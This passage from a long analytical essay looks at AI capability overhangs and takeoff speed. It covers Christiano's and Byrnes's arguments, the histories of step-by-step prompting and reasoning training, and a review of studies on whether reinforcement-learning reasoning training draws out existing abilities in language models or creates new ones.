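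The 99% figure may also depend on how one counts the gains. If a 100× gain and a 10× gain combine to give 1,000×, the second looks like 1% of the total, but it supplies a third of the orders of magnitude. The experiments still show that researchers who test ideas only on small models can reject some that would work much better in larger ones.

### What "algorithmic progress" contains

Byrnes, who expects a new learning method to produce superintelligence suddenly, used the same evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to argue that people have lumped very different things together. He divides progress into five kinds:

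- Improvements to the core learning method. Apart from the Transformer, he guesses that these have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Techniques that let models handle long texts. He considers these important but doesn't know how to put a number on them.
- Tuning for particular chips and training set-ups. This work never ends, because the hardware keeps changing, but no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.
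- Better training text, including text written by experts or by stronger models.
- Changes that are hard to describe as efficiency, such as training on human preferences, reasoning and tools.

Most of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling belongs to the last group, so Byrnes's small numbers for the first group are weak evidence of how much capability could be unlocked in a finished model.

Byrnes checked the division against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a reduction of about 600×. He suggests the reduction could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from better text. The factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account was possible and didn't measure them separately.

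They leave 100× for everything except hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits algorithmic progress with a 700× fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error. The two figures use different measures, but the gap between them shows how little agreement there is even about a small, well-known model.

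Byrnes also doubts Amodei's guess that algorithmic gains have reached about 4× a year, which would come to 16,000× over seven years. Some of that may be double counting. If a company buys more chips, and its use of them drops from 60% to 40% of capacity and then returns to 60%, it could record a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But an outsider comparing the two years would see the same efficiency and more chips. Several readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and hadn't claimed it for all seven years.

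*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested about six innovations, and one reader objected that the field has produced more than 40. A co-author replied that the study covers only the period up to 2023 and that several of the later innovations are important. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, rewrote his post after this and other criticism and raised his estimate for the core learning method from 3–5× to 10×. The long tail of small gains is therefore probably larger than the experiments suggest, but it would have to be much larger to match the Transformer.

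Byrnes sees the history of language models as weak evidence that researchers get close to the limit of a method fairly quickly once they start using it. If that is true of the next method, it won't need thousands of person-years of small improvements before it becomes powerful. A shortage of small gains would therefore make a sudden release more likely after a new kind of AI arrives, but it wouldn't help predict when that will be. However, much of the gain language models got from better text did take years of work.

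### What a forecaster can learn from the record

Suppose that developers find ten small enhancements a year, each worth 0.085 OOM, and also find one worth 3 OOMs every 20 years on average. The small ones add 0.85 OOM a year and the large ones 0.15, so the long-run average is again 1 OOM a year. There is a 61% chance that ten years will pass without a large gain, since e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61. In that case, the record will look like a fairly steady climb of about 0.85 OOM a year.

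A forecaster who starts out thinking it equally likely that such large gains exist or don't should still see a 38% chance that they exist after ten years without one. A decade without a large gain has a 61% chance if such gains occur in 5% of years and is certain if they don't exist, so the updated probability is 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 1). Although the smooth record is good evidence about a typical year, it is poor evidence about whether rare jumps occur.

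A single large gain is equally weak evidence that the long-run trend has changed. In the same example, it would raise the ten-year average from 0.85 to 1.15 OOMs a year, still close to the true figure of 1. A forecaster who expected another 3 OOMs the next year would usually be badly wrong.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier Go programs without learning from human games, and Yudkowsky offered it as evidence that AI progress comes in large lumps. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) that one big AI gain, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often events of each size occur, although two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. He expected AI to resemble other fields, where most of the value comes from many small innovations. As a test, he proposed checking whether citations are concentrated in fewer papers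 in machine learning than in other fields. He acknowledged that this test could miss a difference, because citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field and not the size of its contribution.

The example assumes that discoveries are independent, but real ones may not be. The Transformer made later enhancements possible, and in the technological trends that AI Impacts studied, changes in the rate of progress often coincided with jumps. A large gain should therefore raise expectations for the following years somewhat more than the simple model implies. The evidence from initial training supports a forecast of steady gains in most years, with a small chance each year of a gain worth more than one OOM. That chance is hard to estimate because the record contains only one clear case, the Transformer. It was also a new kind of network that developers had to train from scratch, so it couldn't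 unlock capabilities in existing models.

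## Whether developers use up an overhang before it can cause a jump

A hidden gain causes a jump only if developers haven't already been using a cruder version of it. Suppose an enhancement will eventually be worth 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It adds 1 OOM a year if developers start with a poor version and improve it over three years, but all 3 OOMs at once if everyone overlooks it for three years and then adopts the finished version. Christiano, who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, has given the best-known reasons for expecting developers to start early.

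### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano made the general argument in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay on how quickly AI will transform the world. Developers try to make AI as useful as possible, and they must trade off qualities such as breadth of ability and speed. If an ability is valuable enough, they will build a slow and expensive version as soon as they can, so a better version will improve on something people already use.

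He also put the argument in terms of money. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much, train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and make enormous profits for six months.

Christiano forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

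Astral Codex Ten compares an overhang to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. Such a jump is possible only if the company has spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money. AI companies care a lot about making money, so if a trivial change would make their product ten times better, they would probably adopt it quickly.

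Replying to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky thought the weaker version might come only days or hours earlier. He also thought regulators might keep it off the market, or that it might not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. For enhancements to existing models, the point about exciting results matters more, since developers use up only the gains they notice, and the point about regulators matters less, because a developer can test a new prompt or training method in private.

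One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a better algorithm could suddenly make a crucial problem much easier to solve when the necessary hardware already exists. Christiano knew of no such case with a large economic impact, and replied that even one would shift his view a little.

The argument is harder to apply to a new kind of AI, such as the brain-like system that Byrnes expects. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that developers would combine early versions of such a system with language models. He also argued that they would run inefficient versions on huge clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Byrnes still expected the work on such a system to be nearly finished by the time it did anything language models can't.

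Another reader pointed out that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's learning method must have been useful when it appeared. But researchers who copy the brain may not add the parts in the same order. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, yet someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

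### Neglected improvements as "dry tinder"

In 2023 Christiano applied the argument to language-model agents. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had asked him to explain why it should publish more about what agents could and couldn't do. Critics feared that such information would speed up AI development. Christiano replied that some acceleration now would slow progress later.

At the time, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they invested only millions in agents, he argued, many cheap improvements would go unmade and pile up as "dry tinder". Once agents became profitable, investment would rise sharply and companies would make all those improvements in a short time. With earlier investment, they would make some of them while models were still weak.

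He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, the world would get back about half a day later. Powerful AI would then arrive half a day sooner overall. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how useful later time is for making AI safe. If c is the number of days regained and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, then

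net value = (c × v) − 1

in units of one present day. A few values show how much depends on the two guesses:

| Days regained later | Later day worth the same | Later day worth 2 days now | Later day worth 4 days now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano thought a day of technical safety work would probably be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study dangerous failures directly. His central guess was that half a day would be regained for each day lost, so the trade would break even. He expected the value of time for policy work to rise more steeply, since governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought one day of policy work in 2023 was much better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

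The half-day figure applies only to neglected areas. If everything sped up by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner, so the average for all kinds of progress must be zero. Christiano thought the figure was positive for software and well below zero for better and more plentiful chips, which make later progress faster. Buying up existing chips, by contrast, lets companies train bigger models next year, but after that they have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips and eventually to build new factories.

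These numbers are guesses, and Christiano said his post wasn't a complete argument. He tentatively thought better agents would make the world safer overall, partly because people can follow the steps such agents take, but he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up their development.

Developers no longer neglect agents, and the gains from better scaffolds seem to have shrunk since late 2024, as Christiano's argument implies they would once developers invested in agents. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own scaffold, which suggests that some overhang remains.

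### How early people found step-by-step prompting

Christiano's best evidence was the history of step-by-step prompting. He wrote that several people had found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. It didn't spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well.

*NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, dates the discovery of step-by-step prompting to July 2020. Some of the first users reached GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. The model failed at most simple multiplication problems, but users could get it to solve them by writing a scene in which a character worked through each step. Several academic groups later rediscovered the method and gave it names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought".

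An early experiment, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, shows how laborious the method was. Its author wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He asked it to break the problem into steps, then set up one copy of the model to pick out the next number and another to keep a running total. This worked for small sums, but GPT-3 struggled with larger ones. He almost gave up several times because the right prompts were so hard to find.

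Critics disagree about this history. One argued in 2023 that the idea stayed within a small circle of AI Dungeon users for years, and that this delay slowed AI progress considerably. A sceptic replied that people at the leading companies had discussed the idea many times, and that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it.

Both accounts can be partly right, because people can find an enhancement without using it up. About 18 months passed between the first discoveries and the paper by Wei and colleagues that measured the effect systematically. The record supports Christiano's claim that people find simple ideas early, but much of the gain can still go unused for more than a year after the discovery.

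### A disagreement about reinforcement learning

In the discussion of Christiano's 2023 post, he and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also disagreed about which enhancement would matter next. Christiano expected agents to improve mainly by imitating the steps people take, writing out their reasoning and using tools. Habryka expected developers to rely more on end-to-end reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the final result of a long task and lets training shape all the steps in between. Habryka wasn't very confident, but guessed that this would make a big difference to performance. Christiano guessed that it would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from training on human preferences.

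The results from reasoning models support Habryka on this point. OpenAI trained o1 largely through reinforcement learning, other companies did the same, and the gains were far from marginal. But Christiano had also offered to bet that the gaps would grow between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning and its answers with tools. He expected models trained end to end to keep reasoning in steps that people could at least superficially follow. Reasoning models have widened the gap between immediate and reasoned answers, and the first ones did write mostly readable reasoning.

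Christiano's general argument doesn't require anyone to know in advance where the gains are, so his mistake about one technique doesn't refute it. Habryka had publicly described the right direction more than a year before o1, so the basic idea was already available. But the episode shows how hard it is to estimate the size of an overhang from outside, since someone who had thought about agents for years saw the potential for gains and expected them to be small.

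### What can keep an overhang unused

One possible obstacle is that a technique doesn't work until models are good enough. *NN Inner Monologue* offers a simple explanation of how this could happen with step-by-step reasoning. If a model gets each step of an n-step problem right with probability P, it solves the whole problem with probability Pⁿ. A model that gets 90% of steps right solves a five-step problem 59% of the time, and one that gets 99% right solves it 95% of the time. This may be why writing out the steps didn't help small models.

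A technique that failed on a weak model becomes part of an overhang if models improve enough for it to work and nobody tries it again. Before then, it offers no gain and isn't part of an overhang. A company that retests old ideas on every new model will collect most of these gains soon after they become available.

High fixed costs are a more serious obstacle. Christiano's argument about money assumes that half the investment buys something worth having. That assumption fails if a technique does nothing until a company has spent the full amount or made several changes together. Jeffrey Heninger gives an example from fibre-optic cable in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Most new generations of cable needed one significant change, but the fourth needed three at once. It came later than expected from the trend, and performance then rose quickly until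 it caught up.

Reasoning training required a base model that could already succeed some of the time, and few companies had one in 2023. Those companies also had the most to gain from trying reasoning training, so the requirement limited who could use up the overhang more than it limited whether anyone would.

### How long reasoning training stayed secret

Secrecy can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. In November 2023, news outlets reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. Many observers thought it was an early form of the work behind o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released R1, with the model's weights and a description of its training.

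The full recipe was public within about four months of o1's release, and about 14 months after the first reports of Q*. Neither figure is exactly how long OpenAI had the technique to itself. OpenAI must have started before the rumours, which would make its lead longer, but rivals may already have been working on similar methods in private, which would make it shorter. The release of o1 probably also helped rivals by proving that the approach could work.

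Suppose a company steadily improves a secret technique for 14 months until it is worth 2 OOMs. Its employees see a gain of about 0.14 OOM a month, while everyone else sees all 2 OOMs at once on the day of release. The company has used up the overhang gradually, but governments and outside testers still face a jump.

Reasoning training was one of the most valuable enhancements found so far, and rivals had strong reason to copy it. Its spread suggests that a developer can hide months of progress, perhaps more than a year's, but probably can't keep such a technique secret for many years. This is only one case, though, and rivals copied the technique after OpenAI had started selling models trained with it. A company that used a technique only for its own research would give rivals much less information.

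### Whether a pause would create an overhang

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that a pause could make later progress more sudden, because developers can't use up an overhang while the law forbids it. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years during that time, the same budget will buy almost six times as much when the ban ends. Companies could then immediately train much larger models, and society would have had no time to get used to intermediate ones.

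Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A precedent would be a technology that stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while an important input continued to improve. After the restriction ended, progress would be unusually fast until it returned to the old trend. He found no good example.

The closest case was the record for the fastest vehicle on land. It stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not rise significantly until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them. The first jet-powered car to break the record began two years of very rapid gains, though the record never quite returned to its earlier trend and soon stalled again. Heninger noted that the record had little economic or military value, and that somebody might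 have built a jet car sooner if it had mattered more. This supports Christiano's view, since the overhang lasted in a field where few people had a reason to use it up.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved a lot in those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper when the ban ended. He couldn't find reliable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

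He offered several reasons why such overhangs might be rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments that combine DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year.
- A ban drives away investors and talented people, and they may not return quickly.
- A ban on AI would reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would probably improve more slowly too.

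In the discussion of Heninger's post on LessWrong, one reader proposed a counterexample. The naval treaties that followed the Washington conference of 1921–22 limited warship building until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The reader counted each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized carrier and calculated that the US carrier fleet grew from 7.3 at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945, more than eightfold. Heninger checked total naval tonnage and found a possible overhang for the United States, perhaps one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. After consulting a naval historian, he decided the figures were too unreliable to use. The size of a navy also depends mostly on how much a country spends, and the United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan with or without a treaty.

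The same reader argued that AI would develop an overhang even if the historical cases were weak. During a pause, engineers could still design specialised chips, build realistic simulators for training robots, and improve smaller models that the law allowed. All this would be ready for the first large models after the ban. But the reader agreed that AI would be less advanced in 2040 than without a pause, although the year after the ban ended might bring unusually rapid change.

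Heninger's search is a good reason not to assume that a pause would produce a large jump. He concluded only that an overhang is plausible and shouldn't be the default expectation. The search can't rule out an overhang, because governments have rarely halted a valuable technology and then fully lifted the restrictions. Two of his three explanations also depend on how a pause would work. If a treaty collapsed suddenly during a conflict, for example, the ban could end completely and money could return quickly.

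The effect also depends on what the pause forbids. A ban on training larger models would let spare hardware accumulate, but developers who could still work on prompts, scaffolds and light fine-tuning would keep using up the capability overhang in existing models. Christiano thought this would be especially valuable if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design. In that case, he wrote in 2023, the most important thing would be to notice the overhang and slow progress past GPT-4, so that people could get the benefits from relatively safe models.

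A similar disagreement concerns restrictions in general. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that many safety measures make society more fragile, because when they fail they fail all at once. He says people can build up defences as models improve if weak ones spread freely, but will have had no practice if the first model to escape control is a very strong one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, replies that this assumes defenders will keep their advantage as long as they can adapt step by step.

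## Whether reasoning training releases old capabilities or creates new ones

The success of reasoning training, the method behind o1 and R1, is evidence of a large capability overhang only if the underlying models already had most of the ability they showed after training. Researchers have been testing since early 2025 whether the training releases old abilities or creates new ones, and it does some of both.

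### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with a set of tests. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several complete solutions to each problem, often 8 or 16. Its output is partly random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
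3. The program compares each reward with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the words in above-average solutions become more likely and the words in below-average ones less likely.

The slightly changed model then attempts the next batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 48 problems with 16 solutions each, and its longest runs lasted more than 7,000 steps.

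A widely used version of the method, called GRPO, gives each solution a score known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model learns from its own attempts, without worked solutions or marks for individual steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model can therefore find by chance a strategy that no human demonstrated, and that training will reinforce that strategy if it works.

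If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

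pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%. Its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Researchers score a whole test by averaging pass@k over all its problems. Training can raise this average for one attempt and lower it for many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 2% of the time. After training, the model solves one problem 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 40%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 87% to 50%.

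### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts gradually fell.

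On one competition test, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. A model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the stronger R1, however, beat its base model at both small and large numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, while learning from a stronger model can add new ones.

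Others have found the same thing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But these problems were already within its reach, since a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. In the experiments in *What Broke & Why*, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

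### Changing one word in 25

The strongest 2026 evidence for release comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4 billion weights, and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. Then they let the base model write the solutions again, but inserted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. A larger run of the same comparison gave these results:

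| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base and trained models tie at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture beats the trained model there, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

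Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain without any training. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered its pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%. Training had taught the model when to use words it could already write.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They had a base model write the text and steered it towards particular kinds of reasoning using information from a reasoning model. The share of the reasoning model's gain over the base model that they recovered differed greatly between models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained on another model's solutions, so the claim in the title is too simple for at least one of the two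 groups.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the gains without any training. Their method samples complete answers from the base model but strongly favours the most likely ones. If one answer is twice as likely as another, raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. They reported results about as good as reinforcement learning, and sometimes better, though the method needs extra computation for each answer. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on three models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500, an easier test, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. On hard problems, the correct solution may not be among the base model's most likely answers.

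### Training on a thousand examples, or one

If a model can already reason, a little training should bring that ability out. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Adding "Wait" when it was about to stop made it reason for longer and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the result as showing that reasoning ability is latent in the original weights.

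A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model a strategy, though they are certainly too few to teach it mathematics. Yue and colleagues found that examples from a stronger model can add abilities. The model in *s1* also wasn't a pure base model, because it had already been trained to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning on a single problem avoids the first objection, because the model is not trained on anyone else's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) introduced this method, and *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A mathematics problem contains almost no chemistry, so the training must have changed how the model used what it already knew.

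Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* bases the same argument on the amount of training data. Developers once fine-tuned models on as many as 14 million mathematics examples, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now produce far better results. The essay compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. A team may improve the car more by working on aerodynamics during one season than by building a new chassis for the next. Further training can also teach new skills, according to the essay, though it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

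### Random rewards and remembered answers

Even random rewards can raise a model's score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and random ones raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. But models outside the Qwen family improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

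*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a likely explanation, which is that the Qwen model had probably seen much of MATH-500 in its original training, and random rewards may have helped it recall the answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size from Meta. On a newly released test, neither model completed any problems word for word. Part of the gain also came from the model getting used to the prompt format, since the base model had scored much better without it.

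Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards brought steady gains beyond their estimate of the base model's limit, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability. The most surprising evidence that training releases old capabilities therefore disappeared on unseen problems, and the gains from correct rewards are some evidence that training creates new ones.

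Memorisation may not fully explain why random rewards improve some models. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because another study found such gains in other model families too. One possible explanation is that a rule limiting the size of each weight adjustment happens to favour whatever the model already tends to do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to look for dormant ability at different points in a model's original training. The earliest versions barely improved with any rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy only in still later versions.

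Much of the evidence for release comes from Qwen models and well-known tests. Contamination makes base models look more capable at large k, because a model is likely to produce a memorised answer at least once in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues also saw their pattern in a Llama model, so it isn't limited to Qwen. Still, experiments deserve extra weight when the researchers know what the model was trained on.

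### Combining old skills into new ones

Many of these controlled experiments test whether a model that has learned two skills separately can learn to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up operations on strings of characters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that apply one operation after another. The model learned combinations it had never seen and solved longer chains than any it had trained on. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already knew each one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data produced none of these abilities.

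In a blog post with the same title, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single operations didn't teach the model to combine them. They also argue that when models get many attempts at each problem (large k), base models catch up with the trained ones only on tasks where the base models already do well. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) also reports new strategies, in an artificial setting where the researchers know exactly what the original training contained.

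In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Their scores stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first learned from some two-part examples. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained more capable models on ordinary mathematics problems chained in pairs. After this training, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

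Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers the best explanation of these conflicting results. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. The test problems required two to four operations in a row, including both kinds. Three small models first learned each operation separately, and Qu gave some versions 100 or 300 examples of combinations before applying the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows pass@1 before and after:

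| Examples of combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Without examples, two of the three models learned nothing, although they could carry out each operation almost perfectly. Gemma, a Google model, did learn, apparently because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough to get learning started. With 100 examples, training also raised Qwen3's pass@64, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 18% to 48%.

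Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities depends on what the model can already do. If the model can already produce complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the necessary skills and occasionally combines them correctly, training can turn this into a reliable new ability. If it never succeeds, this kind of training does nothing. The evidence comes from toy problems and very small models, but the explanation fits how the training works.

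Developers can also make rare successes easier to find. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), ordinary rewards failed to teach a model a behaviour it produced about 0.5% of the time, while rewards for partial progress raised that rate to nearly 50%. Cai and colleagues identified problems near or just beyond a model's limit and gave it a few worked solutions from a teacher before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain presumably came from the teacher.

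### Wider coverage on ordinary problems

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found evidence that reinforcement learning can create new capabilities outside toy problems. They trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. For the version saved after 4 billion of the planned 50 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32, although some runs failed. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which they attributed to the fine-tuning.

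That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and a base model may need hundreds to catch up. Bansal and colleagues also found that gains on harder mathematics depended on the model's original training data. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to that data increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large.

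Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same trained model. On most mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. On a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

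Sixteen attempts by the base model are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model uses a strategy in 2% of its attempts, a sample of 16 will miss it 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove that coverage can grow without any new strategies. For example, a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts has a 1% chance of turning up in 1,024 attempts. If training makes it appear once in 100, it will almost certainly turn up.

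Pass@k can also give a base model credit for lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if another model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. By that measure, the trained model outscored the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

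Yue and colleagues had tried to rule out luck by reading the base model's solutions. Among the hardest problems it solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Those samples are small, but base models also caught up in programming, where passing every test by chance is nearly impossible, so lucky guesses explain only part of the pattern.

### Longer training

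Most of these runs are short. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a version of their model from step 460. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training can broaden coverage. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a model whose accuracy seemed to have levelled off at 30% but rose to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings out latent ability, while longer training can add modest but real improvements.

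Khatri and colleagues measured how performance grows with reinforcement-learning computation, C, for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. They found an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

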